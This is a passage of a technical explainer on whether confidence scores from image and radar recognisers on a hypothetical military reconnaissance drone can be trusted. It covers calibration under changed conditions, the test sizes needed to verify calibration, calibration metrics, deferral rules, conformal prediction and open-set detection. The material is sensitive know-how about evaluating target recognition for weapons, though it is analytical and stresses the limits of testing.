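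The newer designs stayed better calibrated when conditions changed, partly because they happened to be underconfident beforehand. Hekler and colleagues found that changed conditions generally raise confidence relative to accuracy, which moved the underconfident networks closer to being calibrated. On a fresh set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the ECE of the three newer designs fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand can remove this advantage. At the two strongest levels of distortion, the ECE of a network called EVA was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

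A military recogniser may not benefit in this way, because it usually has few classes and far fewer training images. Hekler and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They adapted networks pre-trained on ImageNet to four medical datasets, which contained from about 800 to 110,000 images. When they distorted the skin images in one of these datasets, calibration error rose along with the error rate in every design, including the newer ones. They suggest that the robustness seen on ImageNet comes from training on vast amounts of similar data, which an army does not have for enemy launchers.

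### Radar, infrared and overhead images

There is little public evidence on calibration for radar. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares calibration methods on MSTAR, the public radar dataset, but describes the difference between MSTAR's training and test images as relatively modest. The researchers simulated a larger difference by cutting the amount of training data, which is more like a shortage of examples than a new theatre. Larger changes are likely in the field. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes.

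Infrared drone images also vary widely with time of day, altitude, weather and sensor (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one infrared detector's performance score fell from 77.6 on clean images to 28.1 with added noise and 7.9 with simulated snow. Its confidence would have had to fall just as steeply to stay calibrated, and detection scores cannot show whether it did.

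*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a method that combines optical and radar images to classify the ground pixel by pixel. On cloudy scenes, its ECE was 0.0053, compared with 0.0120 for an overconfident competing method. But the method was designed for cloud, so this is weak evidence about calibration in conditions that nobody planned for.

Calibration errors are larger for detectors used on road-camera images. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that, compared with clear weather, the ECE of the detector DETR rose from 0.438 to 0.579 at night, and that of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.202 to 0.284 in rain. The calibration of lighter, single-stage detectors changed less. DETR was already badly miscalibrated in clear weather, so darkness explains only part of its error at night.

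### Why a correction from the test range may fail in a new theatre

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the temperature come from the same population as those the system will later process. When this assumption fails, calibration can be much worse, even in simple tasks. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network calibrated on two sets of digits had roughly ten times the calibration error on a third.

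A change in the mix of vehicles alone can break calibration. Suppose the test range has equal numbers of launchers and military trucks, and 90% of the vehicles that receive "launcher 0.9, military truck 0.1" are launchers, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a theatre with 20 trucks for every launcher, the odds for the same images are 9 to 20, so only 31% of those vehicles are launchers, though the drone still reports 0.9. Analysts who knew the new mix could correct for it with the same arithmetic, but enemies usually keep their launcher numbers secret.

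The images may also change. A temperature fitted on the range compensates for the overconfidence found there, but dust or new camouflage may lower accuracy without lowering the confidence scores by the same amount. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that miscalibration can differ by class, object size and region, so a single temperature may help with some vehicles and hurt with others. No temperature can deal with a towed howitzer, because every label the drone could give it would be wrong.

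Some researchers try to train networks to stay calibrated in new conditions without using data from those conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that its method had the lowest calibration error of those compared on a set of medical images, but was only competitive on satellite images. In the same tests, an established training method called AugMix did well on artificial distortions but poorly on real changes of conditions, which is a reason to distrust artificial distortions as a test.

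Developers could instead fit a new temperature in the theatre. *VERDICT* (2026) tried this with software that extracts information from documents. Using 100 labelled local examples reduced the ECE in all eight new settings, but only to between 0.069 and 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 in the original conditions. To label examples for the drone, someone would have to establish what each vehicle really was, perhaps with a second sensor or a person on the ground.

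Even successful recalibration does not restore accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. A recalibrated drone in fog might report suitably low confidence and return "unknown" for most vehicles.

A programme can reasonably use calibration results from the test range to choose between network designs, but it cannot assume that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 will still be right 90% of the time elsewhere. Minderer and colleagues found that the networks best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were generally also the best calibrated on altered ones, although calibration generally worsened with stronger distortion. Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on ordinary test data does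 not usually carry over to changed conditions. These findings are compatible because Ovadia's team compared methods of estimating uncertainty, while Minderer's compared network designs.

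## Can testers verify that reported confidence is correct?

Checking the example drone's confidence takes far more data than it might seem, even on a test range. Suppose for now that the range matches the battlefield exactly, so the only problem is the size of the trial.

### How many cases one accuracy figure takes

To check whether labels given at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, testers photograph n vehicles, establish what each one really is, and count the share of correct labels. Each case scores 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is p, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a standard error of

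SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

In about 95% of trials, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. Setting 1.96 × SE equal to the margin m that the testers want, and solving for n, gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an accuracy near 0.9 and a margin of 2 percentage points, testers need 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 cases. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many.

Those 865 cases give one accuracy figure. Ten confidence bins, four labels and five conditions (say clear air, dust, rain, snow and dusk) make 200 combinations, which would take about 173,000 cases if each needed 865. The number needed varies from about 96 cases where accuracy is near 0.99 to 2,401 where it is near 0.5. At 12 detections a minute, the operator's four drones would need 240 hours of flying to collect 173,000 detections, even if the detections were spread evenly over the combinations. Someone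 would also have to confirm the identity of every vehicle. About ten of the 200 figures would still be off by more than 2 points, because a 95% margin misses the true value one time in 20.

Finding a large error takes much less test data. In the 1,000-vehicle trial used earlier to explain calibration error, the top bin's gap of 10 points is far larger than its standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lowest bin's gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, because the bin has 200 vehicles and a standard error of 3.5 points.

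### Trials that allow no errors

Some requirements set a minimum accuracy, for example that at least 99% of the "launcher" labels the drone returns must be right. Testers can check this with a trial that the system fails if it makes a single mistake. If the true accuracy is a, the probability of n independent correct labels in a row is aⁿ. For the trial to show an accuracy above a at the 95% level, a system with accuracy a must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

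aⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(a)

| Accuracy to show | Cases, no errors allowed | Cases, one error allowed | True accuracy needed to pass the no-error trial 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 99.96% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 99.996% |

As the last column shows, a system that is 99.5% accurate would fail the 299-case trial more than three times in four, even though it meets a 99% requirement. Allowing one error makes good systems more likely to pass, but the trial then needs more cases.

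This kind of trial cannot verify a confidence of 0.9, because a calibrated network should be wrong in one such case out of ten. If the drone gave 59 labels with 0.9 confidence and all were right, testers should conclude that it is underconfident, since a calibrated network would get all 59 right only about 0.2% of the time.

### Why frames from one flight are not independent

Both formulas assume independent cases. In a one-second pass over a truck, the example drone captures 30 frames from nearly the same angle in the same light. If the network mislabels the first frame, it will probably mislabel most of the others.

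Suppose that any two scores from the same pass have a correlation of ρ. The sum of k scores then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ times the variance of one score, where independent scores would give just k. The variance is therefore larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, and the pass is worth only

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent cases. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30 / 15.5, or about two. A longer pass hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is exactly two.

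A tester who needs 865 independent cases therefore needs about 447 passes. A tester who stops after 29 passes will have 870 frames and may report a margin of error of 2 points, but the real margin is about 8. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and testers would have to estimate the actual correlation from their own data. Separate passes are also correlated if they show the same vehicle or take place on the same afternoon, so a contract that specifies a number of test images should also specify how many vehicles, sites and days they must come from.

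### Why measured calibration error is biased

If a perfectly calibrated network assigns 100 labels with 0.9 confidence, 90 will be right on average, but the number in any one trial may be 87 or 92. The standard error is 3 percentage points, and in a normal distribution the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Testers will therefore measure an average gap of about 2.4 points between reported confidence and accuracy, although the true gap is zero.

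Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these chance gaps do not cancel. In the 1,000-vehicle trial, a perfectly calibrated network would have had an ECE of about 0.015 from chance alone. The measured value was 0.084, so most of the error was real miscalibration. But a perfectly calibrated network would usually fail a requirement of "ECE below 0.01" in a trial of that size.

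Binning also biases the estimate in the other direction, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can never make the true calibration error look larger and can make it look much smaller. For any choice of bins, they constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured the effect on an ImageNet classifier whose confidence had been corrected with Platt scaling, a method similar to temperature scaling. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed at least twice that.

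Finer bins hide less but contain fewer cases, which makes the chance gaps larger. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting that reduces this second problem. It uses squared gaps and subtracts from each one the amount that chance would be expected to contribute:

corrected squared gap = (confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

In a bin of 100 cases with 90 correct, the correction subtracts 0.09 / 99, or about 0.0009, which is the square of the 3-point (0.03) standard error. The corrected estimate provably needs a number of cases that grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the uncorrected estimate needs a number proportional to the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 100 would then take about three times as much data instead of ten times.

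Kumar and colleagues' other remedy, the scaling-binning calibrator, makes the system itself easier to test. Developers first fit a smooth correction to the confidence scores, then divide the results into bins with equal numbers of cases and have the system report only the average of each bin. If a drone can report only ten confidence values, every case in a bin has the same value, so overconfidence at one value can't cancel out underconfidence at another, and testers can measure the calibration error directly. In an experiment with 100 values per class and 1,000 images for fitting, the method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning, an older method that also reports a limited set of values. The method loses some detail, since vehicles with slightly different chances of being launchers now receive the same number, but this seems worth accepting for a requirement that someone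 has to verify.

### Statistical tests of calibration

A tester can also check whether a network's calibration error is too large to be due to chance. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that starts by assuming the network is calibrated. The test calculates a corrected calibration error with two bins, then four, then eight, and so on, because narrower bins reveal local errors that wide ones can miss. It then simulates the errors a perfectly calibrated network would have scored by drawing correct answers at random according to the network's own probabilities. If the real error is larger than nearly all the simulated ones at any bin width, the test rejects the assumption. A stricter threshold at each width keeps the overall rate of false alarms at the chosen level, usually 5%.

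A system can fail the test even though its ECE is lower than that of a system that passes. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a version with an ECE of 1.84% passed and another with 1.57% failed. Lee and colleagues attribute such reversals to noise in the measured ECE, although they also had to use a different test on the second version because it could report only a limited set of values. With 40,000 ImageNet photographs, a network with an ECE of only 0.46% failed. An error that small would hardly matter to an operator, so failing the test does not by itself show that a system is unfit for use.

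A passed test is even weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that it shows only that the data contain no significant evidence against calibration. They suggest that users may then treat the classifier as calibrated until such evidence appears. This convention is reasonable in research, but in acceptance testing it would reward a developer for running a small trial. If the drone gives 100 labels with 0.9 confidence and 85 are right, a simple test at the 5% level does not reject calibration, yet the true accuracy could plausibly be from 78 to 92%.

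Under a safer rule, the developer must show that the whole 95% interval for the network's accuracy lies within a stated tolerance, such as 5 points either side of the reported confidence. If a network reported 0.9 confidence on 100 labels and got exactly 90 right, it would still fail, because its interval runs from 84 to 96%. With the same accuracy on 865 independent cases, it would pass comfortably.

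Lee and colleagues also worked out the smallest calibration error that any test can reliably detect. It shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s / (4s + K − 1))

where n is the number of independent cases, K is the number of classes and s describes how smoothly the calibration gap varies with the predicted probabilities. If the gap cannot change faster than some fixed rate, s is 1. Checking only whether the top label is right reduces the problem to two classes, and testers then need about 5.7 times as many cases to detect an error half as large. Checking the full list of four probabilities takes about 11 times as many.

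Without the smoothness assumption, testers cannot detect miscalibration. A network could in principle be overconfident at 0.901, underconfident at 0.902, overconfident again at 0.903, and so on at ever finer intervals. Lee and colleagues proved that if the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary in this way, no test can distinguish a calibrated network from one with a calibration error of 0.1 better than guessing, however many cases it uses. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way. Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that smoothness is plausible for image classifiers, but the argument depends on a condition they call essentially unverifiable. An evaluator who certifies calibration therefore relies on an assumption as well as data.

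### Distance from calibration

ECE is also flawed because tiny changes in a network's output can change it enormously. If half the vehicles on a range are launchers and half are trucks, a network that gives every vehicle a 0.5 probability of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero. If it then gives launchers 0.501 and trucks 0.499, its ECE jumps to 0.499, because every vehicle at 0.501 is a launcher and none at 0.499 is. Yet the network has become slightly more informative, and an operator would notice no difference in the displayed numbers.

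*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more abstract version of this example and proposes a different measure, the distance from calibration. This is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, the distance is at most 0.001, because moving every prediction back to 0.5 would calibrate them perfectly.

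Testers cannot calculate this distance exactly from the usual trial record, because it depends on which inputs received which predictions, and the record lists only predictions and correct answers. Błasiok and colleagues proved that two systems can produce identical records while one is much further from calibration than the other. If the larger distance is about 0.1, the smaller may be about 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

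Błasiok and colleagues found usable upper bounds on the distance from calibration. For yes-or-no predictions such as "launcher or not", the distance is at most the binned calibration error plus the width of the widest bin. A drone with a binned error of 0.03 across ten equal bins is therefore at most 0.13 from calibration, before allowing for sampling error. To lower the bound to 0.05, testers would need 50 bins, and so more data. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend the Laplace kernel calibration error, which needs no bins. It compares every pair of outputs and gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions, so it rises when neighbouring predictions err in the same direction.

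These measures are better founded than ECE with arbitrary bins, but verifying them can still require a very large number of test cases. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) reports a concurrent result by Gopalan, Stavropoulos, Talwar and Tankala on a version of the distance that allows changes only to the reported numbers. If testers have only predictions and answers, distinguishing a larger value of this distance from a much smaller one can take a number of cases proportional to the square root of the number of possible inputs. For camera images, the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may be easier to check, but testers would need some other reason to believe that theirs is.

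### Confidence in this particular situation

An operator who sees "launcher 0.9" wants to know how likely it is that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher, at this range and in this light. Calibration is an average over many identifications, so the drone's 0.9 labels could be right 98% of the time in open country and 60% of the time beside buildings and still be calibrated overall.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied what can be guaranteed about predictions beyond their average accuracy, assuming only that test cases and future cases come from the same source. The predictions were ranges for a numerical quantity, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, that should contain the true value 95% of the time. This rate can be guaranteed on average over all patients, but the ranges could still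 be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for the rest. It is known that the rate cannot be guaranteed for each individual patient unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average, because nobody can rule out that the data behave differently for patients with exactly those characteristics.

Barber and colleagues then tried a compromise that requires 95% coverage only in subgroups that make up at least 10% of the population. One way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all cases are then misses, so even if they all fall in one subgroup, they make up at most 5% of it. But ranges that cover 99.5% of cases are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method does substantially better. Useful guarantees are possible if the subgroups come from a restricted list. Researchers are still looking for weaker guarantees that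 are both achievable and useful, as in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025).

The result for classification is closer to the drone's case. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) examines intervals meant to contain the true probability of a yes-or-no label, such as the probability that a vehicle with this exact image is a launcher. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 for every image of a certain kind. Barber's formula shows that, without assumptions, the average length of a 95% interval is at least 0.75, however many images testers collect. If the true probability is 0.5, the minimum is 0.95, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

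A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so testers see each image once, with one correct answer. They therefore cannot distinguish a case where every image has a 90% chance of showing a launcher from one where 90% of the images certainly show a launcher and 10% certainly do not, because both produce the same data. An interval for the probability that a particular image shows a launcher must usually extend to 0 or 1 to be valid in both cases.

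Developers work around this limit by assuming that similar images have similar probabilities. The assumption is reasonable for two photographs of the same truck taken a second apart, but less so for a launcher and a crane truck that look alike from above. Testers can therefore verify that labels reported with 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time in a named situation, such as beside buildings at dusk, if they collect enough cases there. They cannot do this for every situation an operator might have in mind, so a requirement that confidence be "correct in this situation" is testable only if it lists the situations.

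### Test data do not come from the future battlefield

All the calculations so far assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. Testers cannot draw such a sample from a future war. The enemy will choose the vehicles, the camouflage and often the place and the weather, and may choose them because the recogniser handles them badly.

Testers cannot learn how accurate the drone will be in the theatre by collecting more data from the range. With 173,000 independent cases, they could know its accuracy on the range to within a fraction of a percentage point, but its accuracy in the theatre could still be 70%. Keeping the test data hidden from the developers, as Manual 5000.101 requires, prevents them from tuning the network to the test but does not make the test more like the battlefield.

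A simple bound shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose labels at 0.9 are right 90% of the time on the range, and that in the theatre a share q of the labels given at 0.9 are for vehicles or conditions that the range lacked. If the familiar cases behave as before, accuracy in the theatre lies somewhere between

0.9 × (1 − q) and 0.9 × (1 − q) + q

This is 81 to 91% if q is 10%, and 63 to 93% if q is 30%. The testers do not know q, and the familiar cases may also behave differently than before. Kumar and colleagues list as an open question the general problem of keeping a network calibrated in new conditions without any labelled examples from them.

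### Are partial checks enough for acceptance?

A programme manager might reply that no one has ever tested a weapon or sensor in every future condition, and that armed forces routinely accept equipment on partial evidence. On this view, testers should check the confidence levels that matter, try the worst conditions they can think of, fill the gaps with synthetic data, and monitor the system in service.

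Testing only the important bins greatly reduces the number of cases needed. If only "launcher" labels above 0.8 can lead to an attack, and the testers use two bins and five conditions, the number of combinations falls from 200 to ten and the number of cases from 173,000 to 8,650. The testers must choose the combinations before seeing the results, or they could pick the ones that look good. They should also allow for making ten checks at once, since with ten independent 95% intervals there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. Keeping the chance of any miss to 5% takes about 1,773 cases per combination, or 17,730 in all. That is still expensive, but a large programme could plausibly afford it.

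Testing the worst conditions is also sound. If labels given 0.9 confidence are right at least 85% of the time in each of the five conditions, they will be right at least that often in any mixture of them, so testers do not need to predict how often it will rain. But this holds only for the listed conditions, and people may not recognise the worst ones. A tester thinking about rain and dust could easily have overlooked the change of terrain that made Shaya's radar networks fail.

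Darling and colleagues, who are developing a camera-based system to detect drones, make the best case for synthetic data. Collecting real images of every combination of aircraft, terrain, light, weather and disguise would take too much time and money, so they generate artificial ones. They find images on which an ensemble of networks is uncertain, generate more like them, retrain the networks and measure the uncertainty again. This is a good way to find and repair weaknesses, but it is less useful as proof that reported confidence is correct. The results are for simulated images, and searching for uncertainty may miss cases where the networks agree on a wrong answer, as happened with the ARJ21 jet in Huang and Mayer's aircraft study. Darling and colleagues ask how much synthetic testing is enough but do not answer the question.

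Monitoring in service is the only one of these checks that uses data from the theatre. Darling and colleagues propose tracking a system's uncertainty over time to detect worn sensors or changed conditions. This works without knowing the correct labels, but it would miss a fall in accuracy that left the confidence scores unchanged. To detect such a fall, someone must establish what the vehicles really were. If the accuracy of labels reported with 0.9 confidence drops to 80%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 100 independent checked labels to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. The four drones could produce that many detections in under ten minutes, but confirming them might take weeks, and about 20 of the 100 labels would be wrong. The checked vehicles should also be a random sample. If units check only the vehicles they attack, they will miss the launchers that the drone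 labelled as trucks.

Partial checks can support a limited approval that names the labels, confidence levels and conditions tested, gives the margin for each, and lapses if monitoring finds a change. Such an approval seems adequate for an unarmed drone whose operator examines each vehicle independently before anyone acts. The same checks are much weaker support for approving a weapon that attacks whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, because an error in an untested condition could kill someone before monitoring detected it.

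## When should a recognition system decline to classify?

Every time the example drone returns "unknown", someone has to examine the vehicle or let it go. Declining to classify is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would have been worse than the extra work and the missed vehicles.

### Chow's rule

Chao K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, published the optimal rule for this trade-off in 1970. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, an error costs 100 and a deferral costs 5, in any unit. If the top label has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p). The drone should answer only when this is less than the cost of deferring:

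100 × (1 − p) < 5, so p > 0.95

At a probability of 0.98, the expected loss from answering is 2, so the drone should give the label. At 0.90 the expected loss is 10, so the drone should defer. In general, the probability threshold is 1 − d/e, where d is the loss from declining and e is the loss from an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule for any number of classes and lets d vary from one input to the next, which is useful because the loss from deferring is greater when the operator is busy. For an armed drone, d would also include the consequences of not firing.

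The rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Testers should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold.

Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a launcher is far worse than mistaking a military truck for one, but the simple rule treats all errors alike. Suppose the network's probabilities are 0.96 for launcher, 0.03 for military truck and 0.01 for civilian vehicle. If every error carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty for answering "launcher" is 4, and the drone should give that label. If the penalty for mistaking a civilian vehicle for a launcher is instead 1,000, the expected penalty is 0.03 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13, and the drone should defer. A single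 confidence threshold cannot make this distinction because it does not account for which other labels might be right.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says it is impossible in practice to know them exactly. In the earlier trial of 1,000 vehicles, labels in the top bin had an average confidence of 0.96 but were right only 86% of the time. The rule would accept a label at 0.96 because its expected cost appears to be 4, but the real average cost would be 14, nearly three times the cost of a deferral.

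*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when probability estimates are badly wrong and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds would help with the earlier network, which was more reliable about tanks than about launchers at the same confidence.

### Coverage and selective error

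Developers can also choose a threshold from measured errors, without relying on the probabilities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. Suppose an improved network labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 80 wrong. With a certain threshold, the drone keeps 800 of the labels, of which 16 are wrong:

coverage = 800 / 1,000 = 80%

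selective error = 16 / 800 = 2%

Without the threshold, coverage would be 100% and the error rate 8%. The threshold prevents 64 errors but also withholds 136 correct labels. At the costs used above, it reduces the total cost from 8,000 (80 errors) to 2,600 (16 errors and 200 deferrals). If each deferral cost more than 32, having the drone label everything would give a lower total cost.

Raising the confidence threshold always lowers coverage and usually lowers selective error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer to set a target error rate rather than costs, because people find it hard to put a meaningful cost on, for example, disengaging an autopilot. For this purpose, the confidence scores need good resolution but not calibration, because they only have to rank correct labels above wrong ones.

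### Selection with a guaranteed error rate

The 2% error rate comes from one trial, so the true rate could be higher. Developers who try many thresholds and keep the best one are also likely to pick one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for both problems.

Developers run the trained network on a new set of labelled images and sort the results by confidence. They start with a threshold near the middle and count the errors above it. They then calculate the highest error rate b that is still plausible given that count, by solving

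Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / t, summed from j = 0 to k

Here n is the number of images above the threshold, k is the number of errors among them, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. On the right, δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false, and t is the number of thresholds the developers will try. If b is below the target, they try a lower threshold to gain coverage, and otherwise they try a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 images require only ten thresholds.

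If δ is 5%, the drone's 16 errors in 800 labels give an upper bound of about 3.7% on its selective error, so its developers could not guarantee 2%. If they raised the threshold and 500 labels remained, they could guarantee 2% only if at most two were wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network with an overall error rate of about 6.5% classified 79% of the test images with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%. ImageNet was much harder. A 50-layer network classified 65% of the images with an error target of 10%, 49% at 5% and only 26% at 2%. The measured error stayed below the bound in every test they reported. Newer networks make fewer errors, so they should classify more images at the same target.

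The guarantee requires the labelled images and the future inputs to be independent samples from the same population. Thirty frames from one pass over a truck are not independent, and images from a new theatre come from a different population. The guarantee also covers only the overall error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv left control of false positives and false negatives to later work, so a system with a selective error of 2% could have a much higher error rate for launchers.

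### Conformal prediction

A system can also return several labels when it cannot identify one with enough confidence. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, produces a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method builds on an existing model rather than solving the prediction problem again.

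In a common version, developers run the network on, say, 99 labelled vehicles that it did not train on. For each vehicle, they subtract the probability the network gave the true label from 1, so a high result means a poor prediction. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.85. For each new vehicle, the drone returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A vehicle with 0.93 for tank gets only that label, while one with 0.50 for launcher and 0.45 for military truck gets both.

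This works because the new vehicle is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 if it comes from the same source as the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest results, in which case the set contains its true label. This holds even for a poor network, although such a network will usually return larger sets.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives examples of prediction sets. A clear picture of a fire received only the label "fire". A picture of a traffic accident in light that resembled flames received both "fire" and "traffic collision", so a human reviewer knows what to check.

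The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that this is a weaker assumption than independent samples from one distribution. But the assumption still fails if the new vehicles come from a different theatre. Also, no set of the drone's four labels can include the correct one for a towed howitzer.

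Statisticians call the rate at which the sets contain the true label "coverage", which differs from the share of inputs that a system answers. Coverage is an average over sets of all sizes. Suppose the drone returns one label for 700 vehicles and two labels for 300. If 610 of the single labels and 290 of the pairs include the right answer, the overall rate is exactly 90%, but the single labels are right only 87% of the time. A commander who acts only on single labels is relying on the lower figure.

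### Objects that belong to no known class

Open-set recognition classifies objects from known classes and rejects objects from classes absent from training. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) distinguishes three errors. For the drone, labelling a howitzer "tank" is a false acceptance, labelling a launcher "military truck" is a misidentification, and returning "unknown" for a tank is a false rejection. A test set with only the four known classes cannot reveal false acceptances, so selective error on that set does not measure how the drone handles howitzers, even when it is low.

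Most methods score how closely an input resembles the known classes and reject it if the score is too low. The score can be the softmax confidence, but many methods use distances between the network's internal features instead. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which identifies drones from their radio signals, is a clear example. The network converts each signal into a list of numbers, z. For each known class k, the developers calculate the average list μ(k) and a matrix Σ(k) that describes how examples spread around it. The Mahalanobis distance

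d(k) = √[(z − μ(k))ᵀ Σ(k)⁻¹ (z − μ(k))]

then measures how far a new signal is from the class, relative to that spread. The threshold for each class is the average distance of its own examples plus three standard deviations. If the signal is within the threshold of its nearest class, it gets that label; otherwise the system returns "unknown".

Suppose the distances of known launchers average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is 5.5. If a crane truck's nearest class is launcher, the drone returns "unknown" at a distance of 7 but "launcher" at 5. Because the threshold is based only on known vehicles, it controls how many real launchers the drone rejects but not how many unfamiliar vehicles it accepts as launchers.

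A related method, OpenMax, fits an extreme-value distribution to the distances of the examples farthest from the centre of each class. It uses this distribution to estimate the probability that a new input is too far from a class's centre to belong to it. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), this approach can reject unknown images and many images designed to fool the network.

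*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the two measures that researchers usually report. AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel also used, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known ones. This rate is more useful for a requirement because it measures errors at a particular threshold.

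Recent radar results are encouraging, but systems still accept many unknown targets as known. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applied OpenMax to radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo along the line of sight, under several kinds of jamming at once. It accepted 99.75% of known targets and had an AUROC of 90.53%. Neither figure measures the share of unknown targets it accepted at the same threshold. *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition* (Yang and Zhao, 2025) reports a method that rejected 80.30% of unknown targets in experiments on the OpenSAR and FUSAR radar datasets. At that rate, about one in five would still receive a known label.

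*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested a seven-class MSTAR recogniser on several kinds of unfamiliar input. With more training images per known class, the recogniser became much better at detecting vehicle types left out of training, but its detection of the other kinds hardly changed. Collecting more images of known vehicles may therefore help a recogniser detect new types.

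MSTAR probably makes the task look easier than it is. Milligan, in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, notes that reported accuracies often exceed 95% and raises concerns about how representative the data are. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer dataset Shaya used, argues that results on MSTAR cannot show that the recognition problem is solved, because the images were collected under ideal conditions. When Shaya blanked out everything in the MSTAR images except a narrow border of ground, a network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The surrounding ground may likewise help a network reject a vehicle that was left out of training, but a new launcher parked on familiar ground would not provide that clue.

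Training on more radar data did not remove this weakness. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 79.2% on the same narrow border, so it relied on the ground even more.

Shaya's networks could not return "unknown", but their errors show which cases an open-set method would have to catch. When the nearest training images of a vehicle type were 15° from the test angle, the networks assigned 26.4% of its test images to types they had seen at that angle. The share rose to 68.7% at 30° and to 89.5% at 45°, the result reported earlier.

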